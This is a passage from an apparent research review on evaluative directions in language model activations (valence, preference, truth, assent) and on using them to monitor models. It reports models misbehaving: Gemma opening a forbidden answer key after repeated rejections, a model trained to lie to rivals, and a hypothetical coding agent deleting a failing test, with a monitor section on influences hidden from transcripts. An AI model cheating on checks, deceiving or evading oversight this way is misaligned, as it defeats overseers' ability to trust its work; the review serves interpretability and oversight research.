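Most of the effects on behaviour described so far required researchers to alter activations or train the model. Jhaveri and colleagues instead tested what happens when a model keeps failing. They rejected Gemma-3-27B's answers up to seven times in a row, then gave the model a chance to break a rule, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. In control conversations, they replaced the rejections with the same number of neutral replies.

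The model misbehaved in 65% of cases after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. The researchers had trained probes for frustration and desperation on separate stories about setbacks. These probes predicted misbehaviour even after adjusting for the number of rejections, but a judge's rating of how frustrated the model's text sounded did not.

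So a record of failure can change what a model does, and its activations partly predict the change. The cause is less clear, because steering towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by about four points instead of raising it, and steering in a random direction lowered it as much. But the steering was weak, and the model, Gemma-3-27B, was one of the two in which Berg and Kaiser found no robust link between injected valence and choice. The probes measured emotions rather than progress, so the experiment doesn't show whether activation along the value axis or the welfare axis would have fallen with each rejection.

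## Truth and agreement: whether "good" and "yes" are told apart

Several of the directions described so far also respond to truth. The maze vectors distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and Gilg and colleagues found that the preference vector separates true statements from false ones, with a Cohen's d of about 1.9 in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. This is odd if the directions track goodness, because "2 + 2 = 4" is true without being good for anyone.

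If an axis gives a correct sum the same high score as "A stranger returned the lost wallet", the model might represent truth as a kind of goodness. Or the axis might record approval of any sort, since the model would call the sum right and the stranger kind, and both are positive answers. In that case, the axis could also give "Yes, the bridge will collapse" a high score.

### An axis from opinions

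Lu and colleagues make the most direct case for a single axis. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for its opinion of 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They used two formats for each statement, one where the model answered "A" to support it or "B" to oppose it, and another where it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. To find the axis, they ran PCA at each of the model's 48 layers, using a balanced set of 134 of the statements.

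They chose layer 28, where the first components from the two formats were most alike (r = 0.761). The first component at that layer accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and its scores correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

They then steered the model along this axis while it judged the sentiment of news headlines, either by answering "M" for positive or "N" for negative, or by rating them from 0 to 9. Steering towards support made the model judge headlines as more positive, and steering towards opposition made it judge them as more negative. This happened in all eight models they tested, which came from four families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

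### Pleasant words and alphabetical order

Lu and colleagues used the same method to build a word-valence axis and a truth axis for comparison. They built the word-valence axis by having the model say whether words like "gain" and "loss" were positive or negative, and the truth axis by having it say whether claims like "'a' comes before 'b'" were right or wrong. Scores on the opinion axis correlated at 0.964 with scores on the word-valence axis and at 0.995 with scores on the truth axis. With another truth axis, built from sums, the correlation was 0.988. They named their opinion axis the *Valence-Assent Axis* because it seems to cover both what the model finds good and what it accepts as true.

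The directions themselves were much less alike, with similarities of 0.556 for words and 0.640 for the alphabet. This is possible because different directions can still put the same items in nearly the same order.

The name includes "assent" because the axis usually follows the model's opinion of a claim more closely than it follows the facts. For four of the eight models, the table shows how well the axis predicted the model's own answers about the alphabet and how well it predicted the correct answers.

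| Model | Accuracy of the model's answers | AUROC for the model's answers | AUROC for the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69% | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51% | 1.000 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 0.938 | 0.999 |

Gemma's accuracy was close to chance, yet the axis predicted its answers perfectly. The largest Qwen model was the only one of the eight in which the axis predicted the truth better than it predicted the model's answers. An axis that encoded only the model's upcoming answer shouldn't predict the truth better than that answer, unless later layers can still change it.

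### Reasoning that follows the axis

Lu and colleagues also steered models that had to write out their reasoning before answering. Pushing Qwen2.5-14B towards "right" could make it accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet. In one case it correctly wrote that "h" comes before "i" but still concluded that "ice" comes first. When asked whether toads are frogs, it listed their differences if pushed towards "no" and cited their shared classification if pushed towards "yes".

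Another language model sorted the reasoning into types. One type, which the researchers call *coherent hallucination*, is false reasoning that fits the answer. Each unit of steering away from the truth, on the researchers' scale, multiplied the odds of coherent hallucination relative to sound reasoning by about 11 for alphabetical order and about 19 for factual questions. On the factual questions, this steering made coherent hallucination more likely in all eight models, including the largest.

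The axis therefore affects which evidence the model brings up as well as its final answer. But this doesn't help identify what the axis represents, because pushing the model towards "no" would produce arguments for "no" whether the axis stands for badness, falsehood or simply a negative answer.

### Every task asks for a verdict

In all of these tasks, the good or true end of the scale is also the positive answer, whether the model is supporting a statement, calling a headline positive, or saying that a claim is right. The researchers also read the activations just before the answer, when the model has probably already chosen it. An axis that tracked only whether the answer will be positive could produce the same correlations and much of the same steering effect.

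Lu and colleagues suggest that the axis controls whether the model endorses a proposition. They predict that it will have little influence on a question like "3 + 8 = ?", which doesn't ask the model to take a stance. A general axis of goodness should work even when the model isn't asked a question.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly such an overlap can mislead. A model learns a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the other number to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained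 on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, which shows that the true number could still be read from the model, although this probe also had about twice as many training examples.

Lu and colleagues' tasks never separate a good or true item from a positive answer, so it is hard to tell which of these their axis represents. They found the axis with PCA, which uses no labels, so the problem lies in how they name the axis rather than in training it on the wrong label.

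The question may even help to create the axis. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained truth probes on simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without the question "Is the following correct?" in front. The directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, whereas those found with differently worded questions were closely aligned. We would expect this if the question introduces a direction for the model's upcoming answer, but it may also just make the model check the fact in a different way.

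### What the controls rule out

Lu and colleagues' experiments include three controls that bear on this objection.

An axis found with the neutral letters "A" and "B" also shifts choices between "M" and "N", so it can't simply be a preference for the token "A" or the word "yes". But "A" always meant support and "M" always meant positive, and the prompts explained these letters before "B" and "N", so a tendency to pick the first option would produce the same result.

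The rating scales rule that out, because the prompts mentioned 0 first and the push towards support raised the ratings. The axis also works with letters, so a preference for large numbers can't be the whole explanation either. However, 9 always meant complete support or completely positive sentiment, so a high rating was still a positive verdict.

Changing the response format can't fully answer the objection, because a positive answer doesn't depend on a particular word. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that steering along truth directions worked about equally well with yes/no and true/false answers. When models could choose their own words, they sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein".

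The third control comes closest to testing goodness separately from agreement. The model saw a meaningless string of X's followed by two words and had to pick one. Steering along the axis strongly affected its choices for 80 pairs of good and bad words, but had no reliable effect on 20 neutral pairs such as "banana" and "apple". The researchers also varied the order of the words, so the axis doesn't just favour a position. It can therefore influence a choice when there is no claim to accept or reject.

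This is good evidence against the narrowest version of the objection, that the axis encodes only "yes". But the 80 pairs include "true" and "false", "correct" and "incorrect", and "support" and "oppose", which are themselves verdicts. It would help to know whether the effect is as large for "happy" and "sad". Even if it is, the axis may only combine assent with the connotations of words, since "yes" and "right" are favourable words too. None of the three controls includes a bad outcome that calls for a positive answer.

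### Directions for agreement

Other experiments have found directions that change many kinds of verdict. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to reduce *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery, in Llama-3-8B. He computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before the model agreed with a user from the average before it disagreed. Adding this direction cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, the model had agreed with both kinds of statement about equally often.

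*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found something similar in 14 models. A single direction for the model's stance could shift its judgements of moral, other normative and purely descriptive statements. Another direction affected whether the model described something as a moral matter, and it pointed partly away from the stance direction. The models therefore seem to represent the verdict partly separately from the standard used to reach it. If Lu and colleagues' axis is like the stance direction, it could influence judgements of value and fact without representing either.

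But models don't treat all positive responses alike. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separately varied whether a user's claim was correct and whether the model's reply praised the user. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with correct and incorrect claims were almost identical in early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07). The direction for praise had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout. Steering could change each behaviour with little effect on the others. So "approval of any sort" is too broad a description of what these models represent, even if one component dominates when they are asked for a verdict.

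Probes can also read truth separately from goodness. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on several kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B. In one set of examples, the user describes an act and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". If the act is cruel, "This is wrong" is a true statement, but it is about something bad and gives a negative verdict. Probes trained on other kinds of truth, such as facts and definitions, worked well on these examples, where a probe that tracked only goodness or positive verdicts should have failed.

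The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made false statements the expected ones. A probe trained on all the sets together did well. Truth probes may therefore partly learn whether a statement fits the conversation.

### A test that crosses truth, goodness and "yes"

Researchers could test what the Valence-Assent Axis tracks by keeping it fixed and using it to score statements that are bad but true, or good but false. They would also need questions whose correct answer is "yes" when something is bad. The table gives four statements and the correct answers to four questions about each.

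| Statement | Is it true? | Is it false? | Would it be good if true? | Would it be bad if true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smallpox vaccine has saved many lives | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Smallpox has killed many people | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Malaria no longer kills anyone | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The smallpox vaccine has never saved a life | No | Yes | No | Yes |

An axis for truth should score the first two statements high, whatever the question. An axis for goodness should score the first and third high. An axis for positive answers should be high wherever the answer in the table is "yes".

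The axis could also combine these properties, and the design can measure how much each contributes. Half of the "yes" answers concern true statements and half concern false ones, and they are also split evenly between good and bad statements. Subtracting the average score for "no" from the average for "yes" therefore cancels the effects of truth and goodness, and each of those effects can be isolated in the same way. A real experiment would need many statements per row, with similar wording and length, and would have to record the model's own answers in case it gets some wrong.

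A "common currency" axis might instead follow truth when the question is about truth and goodness when the question is about goodness, without reversing when the question asks about falsehood or badness. Averaging over all four questions would make this look like a mixture of truth and goodness, so the scores for each question also need to be compared separately.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) adds "True" or "False" after both correct and incorrect answers, so that neither the answer's style nor the added word alone predicts whether the word matches the answer's correctness. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model says "Yes" when asked if it is.

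In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The possible answers were "Certainly" and "No", so the positive answer meant something bad. Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No". Without this question, the two directions would have been hard to tell apart, because both can make a model refuse harmless requests. The value axis passed a similar test on mathematics answers.

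Goodness is harder to vary independently, because good events are usually described in pleasant words. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which studies how models conflate moral value with grammatical and economic value, reduced this overlap by adding pleasant clauses to immoral scenarios and unpleasant clauses to moral ones. In a separate check with morally neutral sentences, pleasantness alone produced an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.48 for morality. Similar clauses could be added to the statements in the table. For example, the statement that smallpox killed many people could include "during a warm and beautiful spring".

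Putting the question after the statement provides another check, because the activation at the statement's final full stop can't reflect which question will follow. A goodness axis should already separate the vaccine from the disease at that point. If the scores separate only after the model reads the question, and then follow "yes" and "no", the axis is tracking the answer.

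## Whether these directions are one axis

Lu and colleagues' axis follows verdicts of many kinds, and the preference vector separates true statements from false ones. Overlaps like these suggest that models have one general axis of goodness, which researchers keep finding by different routes. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Each direction predicts its own kind of goodness on new examples.
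2. The directions coincide, apart from errors in measuring them.
3. The part they share affects what the model does in every domain.

If the directions were accurate but did not coincide, the model would have several axes. Directions that coincided but affected nothing would form a shared axis that we could read but the model did not use. Williams similarly distinguishes two parts of the "common currency" idea, a shared scale for very different things and the use of that scale to compare options.

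Consistent choices alone show only that a model chooses *as if* it had one scale, which Williams calls an "axiomatic" common currency. They establish neither part, since a program with no scale inside it could choose just as consistently by looking up every pair of options in a table.

### Does each direction predict its own kind of goodness?

This premise is well supported. The main directions for sentiment, emotion, preference, success and assent all sorted examples that researchers had not used to find them. The main doubt is what some of them predict. For instance, the value axis separated working code from code with renamed variables more clearly than from buggy code.

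*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) raises a similar doubt about the welfare axis. In a controlled maze task, it found that a good–bad outcome direction was related to value and that steering with it changed behaviour, but identical outcomes gave different readings when they followed different histories. The reading therefore depends on more than the outcome itself. A signal of surprise would behave this way, much as a £10 prize disappoints someone who expected £100. Directions for good outcomes and for pleasant surprises would agree on most texts, so they are easy to confuse.

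### Why correlated scores do not establish a shared direction

Much of the evidence that the directions coincide consists of correlations between their scores, and these depend on the texts as well as the directions. Let u and w be two directions of length one, and let S be the *covariance matrix* of the activations. It records how much each number in the activation varies across a set of texts (its variance) and how much each pair of numbers varies together. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

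r = uᵀSw / √(uᵀSu × wᵀSw)

The cosine is uᵀw, which does not involve S at all.

Take u = (1, 0) and w = (0.3, 0.954), which have a cosine of 0.3. Suppose the first number has variance 100, the second has variance 1, and they vary independently. Then uᵀSw is 0.3 × 100 = 30, uᵀSu is 100, and wᵀSw is 0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 1 = 9.91. The correlation is 30/√991, or about 0.95. It would be 0.3 if the two variances were equal, and about 0.03 if they were swapped. Scores along the same two directions can therefore be almost perfectly correlated or almost uncorrelated, depending on which texts we score.

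A variance of 100 can easily arise by accident. Suppose the first number is near +10 for the half of a test's questions that call for "right" and near −10 for the half that call for "wrong". Any direction that gives noticeable positive weight to the first number will then sort the questions into the same two groups, so its scores will correlate strongly with those of every other such direction.

Lu and colleagues' results look like this. They report both statistics for all eight of their models, and they measure similarity by the correlation between the coordinates of two axes, which is usually close to the cosine.

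| Compared with the axis from A/B opinions | Correlation of scores | Similarity of the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Axis from pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.861 to 0.993 | 0.327 to 0.684 |
| Axis from true and false claims about the alphabet | 0.741 to 0.999 | 0.382 to 0.804 |
| Axis from the same opinions, given as ratings from 0 to 9 | Not reported | 0.703 to 0.852 |

Similarity to the word axis is lowest in Mistral-7B, at 0.327, so only about 11% of one axis's squared length lies along the other. The scores still correlate at 0.873.

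The last row gives a rough ceiling, because it compares two axes for the same judgements. The word axis falls below that ceiling in all eight models, and the truth axis does in all but the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. These axes overlap far more than random directions would, but in most cases they differ by more than a change of answer format can explain.

Lu and colleagues compared the word axis and the truth axis with the opinion axis, but not with each other. In Qwen2.5-14B, the two similarities are 0.556 and 0.640. Those values are consistent with any similarity between the word axis and the truth axis from −0.28 to 0.99, so the two could point slightly away from each other or be nearly identical.

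### Why a low cosine does not establish separate directions

A low cosine between two probes can also be misleading, because the probes may still predict some of the same preferences. Gilg and colleagues trained a separate preference probe for each of seven personas. The cosines between the probes' directions averaged only 0.09, with a maximum of 0.31. Yet a probe trained on one persona predicted another persona's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44. Even when the persona was always the default assistant, leaving one source of tasks out of the training data produced directions whose cosines with the original ranged from 0.71 to 0.96.

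Gilg and colleagues warn against treating a low cosine between probes as evidence that they read different features. For example, suppose the first number in an activation records how good something is and has a variance of 100, while the second is unrelated to it and has a variance of 1. One probe uses the weights (1, 1) and another uses (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, but by the formula above their scores correlate at 99/101, or about 0.98, because both scores depend mostly on the first number.

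If two directions have a low cosine similarity but their scores are highly correlated, they may track the same property and differ only in incidental components, or they may track different properties that rise and fall together in the texts. To find out which, we need texts in which the properties vary independently.

The ambiguity is worst for fitted probes, which can put weight on incidental numbers to cancel noise. Differences of means and principal components can't do this, so low cosines between them are stronger evidence that the directions differ. Williams reports one such cosine, 0.12, between the maze axis and the main emotion axis. But we don't know how closely two independently built maze axes would match each other, so we can't say how far 0.12 is below the highest cosine we could expect.

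We also need a baseline, since directions taken from text might overlap regardless of what they represent. For emotional valence, this baseline overlap seems to be low. Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow in the same way as their valence direction, and none had an absolute cosine with valence above 0.07. Size and speed belong to Osgood's potency and activity factors, so his three factors separate here roughly as they did in people's ratings. Radwan found an average absolute cosine of 0.038 between his emotion axis and about 100 directions for two-way categories.

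### What researchers have compared

The five meanings of "good" form ten pairs. The table lists the comparisons researchers have made between directions, or between one direction and another kind of goodness. A dash marks a pair for which nobody seems to have published a comparison.

| Pair | Cosine or similarity | Does a direction for one track the other? | Does steering carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
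| Sentiment and emotion | – | Radwan's emotion axes sort film reviews with an AUROC of 0.77 in a Llama model and 0.79 in a Qwen model | In Llama and Mistral models, but not in Qwen or Gemma |
| Sentiment and utility | – | – | – |
| Sentiment and success | – | – | Maze vectors change the tone of answers |
| Sentiment and assent | 0.33 to 0.68, for single words | Scores correlate at 0.86 to 0.99 | The opinion axis shifts verdicts on headlines |
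| Emotion and utility | – | Emotion readings predict Claude's preferences | In Claude, and in five of seven open models |
| Emotion and success | 0.12 | The vector for the rewarded tile falls on the pleasant side | – |
| Emotion and assent | – | – | Emotion vectors change how sycophantic Claude is |
| Utility and success | – | Training a model to prefer a word raises the word's reading on the value axis | The value axis does not make an option more popular |
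| Utility and assent | – | The preference vector separates true from false statements | The opinion axis shifts choices between good and bad words |
| Success and assent | – | Maze vectors track correct answers | Both success axes change whether a model calls its answer correct |

Only two of the ten pairs have a published cosine or similarity, so the claim that the directions coincide is mostly untested. This is partly because researchers used different models. A cosine between directions from different models is meaningless, because the numbers in one model's activations have no fixed relation to those in another's.

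Some of the missing comparisons would take little work to make. Gemma-3-27B has both the preference vector and Berg and Kaiser's valence direction. Qwen3-8B has the value axis, which Jiang and colleagues mainly read at layer 21, and an emotion axis, which Radwan removed at layer 23. Jiang and colleagues note that the effects of the value axis agree with those of the welfare axis, but they do not compare the two directions.

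A model can also have more than one direction for a single meaning. In Claude, the emotion directions for the present speaker were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker. In Qwen3-30B's later layers, the directions for agreeing with correct and incorrect claims were also nearly perpendicular. Anyone proposing a general axis would have to explain these separations too.

### Does the shared part affect behaviour across domains?

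Steering along a direction found in one domain often works in another. Lu and colleagues found their axis with statements about values, but in six of their eight models, steering along it affected ratings of news headlines more than ratings of those statements. In Qwen2.5-14B, the two effects were equal.

The preference vector affects Gemma's moral judgements as well as its choices. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long documents with an ethical problem hidden in a routine request, such as a finance chief tipping off a friend about a company purchase. Adding the vector at the words that described the problem suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. When they subtracted the vector at the matching words in harmless versions of the documents, Gemma invented an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered a neutral passage elsewhere.

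These results show that the directions have broad effects, but not that a *shared* part of the directions produces those effects. In every case, the researchers added a whole direction, including whatever is specific to it. Adding 10 units along one direction also moves the reading along another by 10 times the cosine between them, which is 1.2 units at a cosine of 0.12 and 6.4 units at 0.64. A large enough push can therefore affect another domain even when the overlap is small. Kozlowski and colleagues found such side effects in word vectors, and the effects grew with the cosine.

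Steering along one direction could also affect the property that another direction represents, even if the two directions don't overlap. If we make a model represent its attempt as failing, it may write more gloomily simply because people who are failing usually do. Its later layers would be deriving the gloomy tone from the failure, as they would if someone had told the model it was failing.

Removing a direction is a better test of whether different domains depend on the same thing. Radwan's ablation comes closest to showing that they do, since removing an axis built from stories about emotions damaged the classification of film reviews. But he measured the damage with an outside classifier, and *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* concludes that a very similar axis is "not the sole sentiment-bearing direction". Removing the preference vector changed almost none of Gemma's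 choices, so the result for preferences was negative.

### The value axis and the preference vector

The strongest evidence against a single axis comes from two directions whose names both suggest value. Steering task descriptions along the preference vector controlled Gemma's choices almost completely, but steering an option in the user's list along the value axis never made Qwen3-8B choose it more often. If both directions were the same general axis, raising an option's score along either one should have made the model more likely to choose it.

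Differences between the models could explain part of this. The preference vector hardly steered Qwen-3.5-122B, and Radwan's emotion axis did not steer Qwen models either. But Jiang and colleagues' boundary axis made Qwen3-8B choose a word somewhat more often, so that model can respond to steering at that position. The effect is small, but it is a difference between two directions in the same model on the same task.

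A defender of the single-axis view could reply that the value axis only matters once the model has committed to something. The user's list contains no attempt by the model, so expected success does not apply yet. Jiang and colleagues do find a link between preference and value in text written as the model's own. After they trained models to prefer a word, its reading on the value axis in ordinary sentences of this kind rose about 25 times as much as the readings of control words.

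This shows that learning a preference can change the estimate of success, which we would expect even if the preference and the estimate were separate. A chess player who comes to prefer an opening will probably also feel more confident when playing it. The lack of any effect on choices is harder to reconcile with a common scale for comparing options, because the model was comparing options when it made those choices.

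### Three readings of the evidence

The starting point seems to matter little, which is the best evidence for a single axis. Researchers started with opinions about abortion, stories about grief and moves in an emoji maze, and each time found a direction with effects far outside its original domain. The maze result is especially hard to explain without a single axis, because the tiles had no obvious connection to feelings or to correct answers. If there is one axis, the low cosines would come from noise, differences between layers and artifacts of each method. The preference results offer some support, since several perpendicular directions predicted Gemma's utilities on familiar topics but only the first predicted them well on new topics. The value axis is the weak point in this interpretation, because it should affect the model's choices but doesn't.

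The directions could share a common factor and still be mostly different, as the evaluative scales kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly do in word meaning. In the simplest version, each direction is a mixture of a common direction g and a part of its own, and the separate parts are perpendicular to g and to one another. If direction i has a cosine of aᵢ with g, the cosine between directions i and j is aᵢ × aⱼ.

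If the word, truth and opinion axes in Qwen2.5-14B share a single factor and nothing else, the similarity between the word and truth axes must be between 0.36 and 0.87. Lu and colleagues left out this comparison, but anyone with the model could make it. Geometry alone would also allow much lower values, including negative ones, so a result of 0.1 would count against the single-factor explanation.

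But the common factor might not be goodness. Lu and colleagues' three axes could share a component for giving a positive answer, and emotional directions could share a component for intensity. The factor may also be weak. If the maze axis and the emotion axis contain equal amounts of g, a cosine of 0.12 means that g accounts for only 12% of the squared length of each.

**Separate directions.** On this reading, the directions correlate because good things tend to occur together in the training text and because of how the tests are designed. Tests that ask for a verdict strengthen the correlations by making one large difference dominate the activations. Steering one property also shifts others because the model has learned which properties occur together. This reading also gives the most natural explanation of why the value axis doesn't affect choices, and why Gemma's choices follow the preference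 vector but don't consistently follow injected emotional valence. Similarities of 0.5 and above are harder to explain, because they are too large for unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. On this reading, they must come from something other than goodness, most plausibly the positive answer.

The common-factor interpretation fits the published cosines best, but so few have been published that it could easily be wrong about most of the ten pairs.

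### An experiment that could decide

The experiment needs many evaluative directions in one model. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good place to start, because researchers have already found an opinion axis, a valence direction and a preference probe in it, and the valence direction affects its choices. Researchers would then need to repeat the experiment in a much larger model, because Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may represent preferences in a shared space, while larger models keep them separate.

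For each of the five meanings, we would build six directions from unrelated sets of texts, using a difference of means at the same layer and kind of token. Cosines between directions for the same meaning would give a ceiling for the cosines between different meanings, and directions for properties such as size, length and emotional intensity, built the same way, would give a floor.

The test texts would then vary five properties independently: whether the text does what the user asked, whether it is true, whether it reports a good or bad outcome, whether the person in it is happy, and whether it expresses praise or criticism. Asking the model for a true sentence in some cases and a false one in others would separate success from truth. For example, "A superb documentary follows a gleeful arms dealer through 2020, when smallpox was killing thousands" contains praise, a happy character, a bad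 outcome and a false claim, and it succeeds if the user asked for a false sentence. Two options for each of five properties give 32 combinations, so 50 texts for each would make 1,600. We would also have to check that the model ranks the "good" outcomes higher and can identify which claims are true.

We would next run a factor analysis on the 30 directions. The first factor can be large even when the five meanings are unrelated. For example, if directions for the same meaning had a cosine of 0.8 and directions for different meanings were perpendicular, the analysis would find five equal factors, each accounting for 17% of the total, and their order would be arbitrary. If directions for different meanings had a cosine of 0.3 instead, one factor would account for 41% and the next four for 11% each. Because a factor may fit only the directions used to find it, we would compute it from four meanings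 and test it on the fifth.

The last step is to remove the common factor, both from the directions used for steering and from the model's activations. The three readings then predict different results:

| Measurement | One axis | Common factor | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines between meanings | About as high as within a meaning | Between the floor and the ceiling | Near the floor |
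| Readings on the crossed texts | Every direction responds to all five properties | Each responds mainly to its own property and partly to the others | Each responds only to its own property |
| Steering with what is left of a direction | Little effect anywhere | A clear effect in its own domain and less in others | Nearly the full effect, including any that the model infers |
| Removing the factor from activations | Harm in all five domains | Some harm in all five domains | Little harm |

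The control for removing the factor should disturb the activations as much as the removal does, because Khan and colleagues found that random directions usually disturb them less. A null result from removing one direction would not settle the question, since the model could rely on several related ones. Gilg and colleagues say that settling it for preferences would require removing a larger set of directions together.

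Recording the readings at every layer during steering would also help. If two directions overlap, steering along one changes the readings on both at the steered layer, by an amount we can calculate from the cosine. If steering towards failure leaves the emotion reading unchanged at that layer but changes it a lot ten layers later, the layers in between have computed the emotion from the failure.

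## Using such a direction to monitor what a model treats as desirable

A direction could be useful for oversight even if it is one of several. If the preference vector reliably showed which tasks a model favours, developers could look for harmful ones among them, whether or not the vector also tracked sentiment or truth.

### Scoring options, checkpoints and states

Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and could fix the bug, ask the user for help or delete the test. A monitor could run the model on a description of each option, record the activation at the end of the description and project it onto the preference vector. If deleting the test scored highest, a person could step in before the agent acted. The monitor could also compare the scores with what the agent says. If the agent says it would never delete a test but that option scores highest, the mismatch would be a reason to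 investigate.

Developers could also score *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. If they run the same list of options through every checkpoint, a harmful option that rises in the ranking could reveal a problem before the model acts on it. Jiang and colleagues suggest using their value axis to measure a model's goals or preferences, but they leave it to future work to test whether training a model to misbehave makes it assign a higher value to misbehaviour. Their results call for caution, because the value axis mostly tracked confidence and did not make an option more popular. A high value for deleting the test might only mean that the model correctly expects the deletion to work.

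Jhaveri and colleagues propose monitoring the model's state instead of its options. Existing monitors mostly look for misbehaviour or its immediate precursors. A frustration reading that climbs over a long series of failed attempts might give an earlier warning. They also point out that safety tests usually start with a fresh copy of the model, with no past failures. A model that behaves well in such a test could still cheat after repeated failures, so they recommend also testing models after a history of successes and failures.

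### Why not just ask the model?

Asking a model what it finds desirable is much easier than reading its activations, but training affects how a model talks about itself. Berg and Kaiser note that an answer about an inner state could come from introspection, imitation of human text or a script learned in post-training. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos* that Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 Anthropic model, is itself heavily sceptical of its self-reports. In its welfare assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used emotion probes alongside self-reports and behaviour.

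A monitor that reads only what a model writes can miss what influences its choices. In Berg and Kaiser's zone experiments, hidden valence shifted the model's choice while the text stayed identical, so the transcript contained no sign of the influence. But the researchers added the valence themselves, so the experiments don't show how often such hidden influences arise on their own.

The most detailed comparison of internal readings with self-reports is Martorell and Bianchi's *Don't Ask* (2026). They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each hold 100 ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, and they left these questions out of the conversation that followed. They also built a probe for each state and read it over the reply before the question and again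 at the start of the model's answer.

The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings that Martorell and Bianchi took before asking the question. Over ten turns, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus rose while the probe readings for the same states fell. Even where the two had a reliable positive correlation, the reading explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings. It explained 13.6% when they took the reading after asking the question.

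The question about feelings had itself shifted the reading by about three times the usual spread. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the effect was not specific to feelings. A monitor therefore has to take its reading before anyone asks the model anything.

These results make it harder to treat a mismatch between a model's reports and its activations as a warning sign. If a reading of the activations explains 2% of the variation in a rating, the correlation between them is about 0.14. With normally distributed scores, one would then be above average while the other was below average about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated scores. Such a mismatch is therefore very weak evidence that the model is hiding something.

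A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Martorell and Bianchi checked their probes in two ways. Another model could usually tell which of two steered replies sounded happier, more interested and so on. Replies a model wrote when told to sound happy scored higher than those it wrote when told to do the opposite. Both checks would also succeed if the happiness probe measured only the tone of the reply.

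Researchers could write prompts that ought to be distressing, such as a threat to replace the model, and count how often the internal score and the model's self-report each match the intended label. If the score matched more often, it would be the better guide to how the prompt was labeled. It would not necessarily be the better guide to the model's own state, because the label assumes that a threatened model is distressed, and that has not been established.

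Still, the models do seem to use these directions when they report on their own states, because steering along a probe changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was usually more closely linked to the probe for some other state than to its own, and ratings changed little when the question was about the user's state instead of the model's. Larger models' ratings were no more closely linked to the earlier reading, and they matched their own probes no better.

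### Whose evaluation does the score reflect?

A high monitor score for deleting the test could mean several things. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that current experiments do not distinguish valence, a state that is pleasant or unpleasant to be in, from several related properties. The table applies his distinctions to the coding agent. The predictions in the second column follow from the definitions, but nobody has tested them on such an agent.

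| What a high score for "delete the test" might reflect | What to expect from the agent |
|---|---|
| A preference: the model is disposed to choose this | It tends to delete tests when it can |
| A value judgement: the model classes this as good | It defends deletion when asked, but may not do it |
| Attribution to someone else: the user would be pleased | It deletes tests for users who only want to see a pass |
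| Role-play: the character it is playing would like this | It stops when the prompt calls up another character |
| Valence: representing this puts the model in a positive state | It tries to prolong or repeat the state, perhaps by other means |

The right response differs from row to row. Retraining makes sense if the model has a stable preference for deleting tests, while changing the prompt might be enough if the model is playing a careless programmer. Williams similarly argues that role-play and real functional valence lead to different predictions about which situations are dangerous and which remedies will work.

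He focuses on the studies by Sofroniew and colleagues on emotions, Ren and colleagues on AI well-being, and Han and colleagues on the maze. He thinks all three meet the undemanding criteria for functional valence. They found internal states that are positive or negative, vary in strength, change from moment to moment, and respond to circumstances fairly systematically without anyone having to ask. But a belief about someone else's feelings could meet these criteria too.

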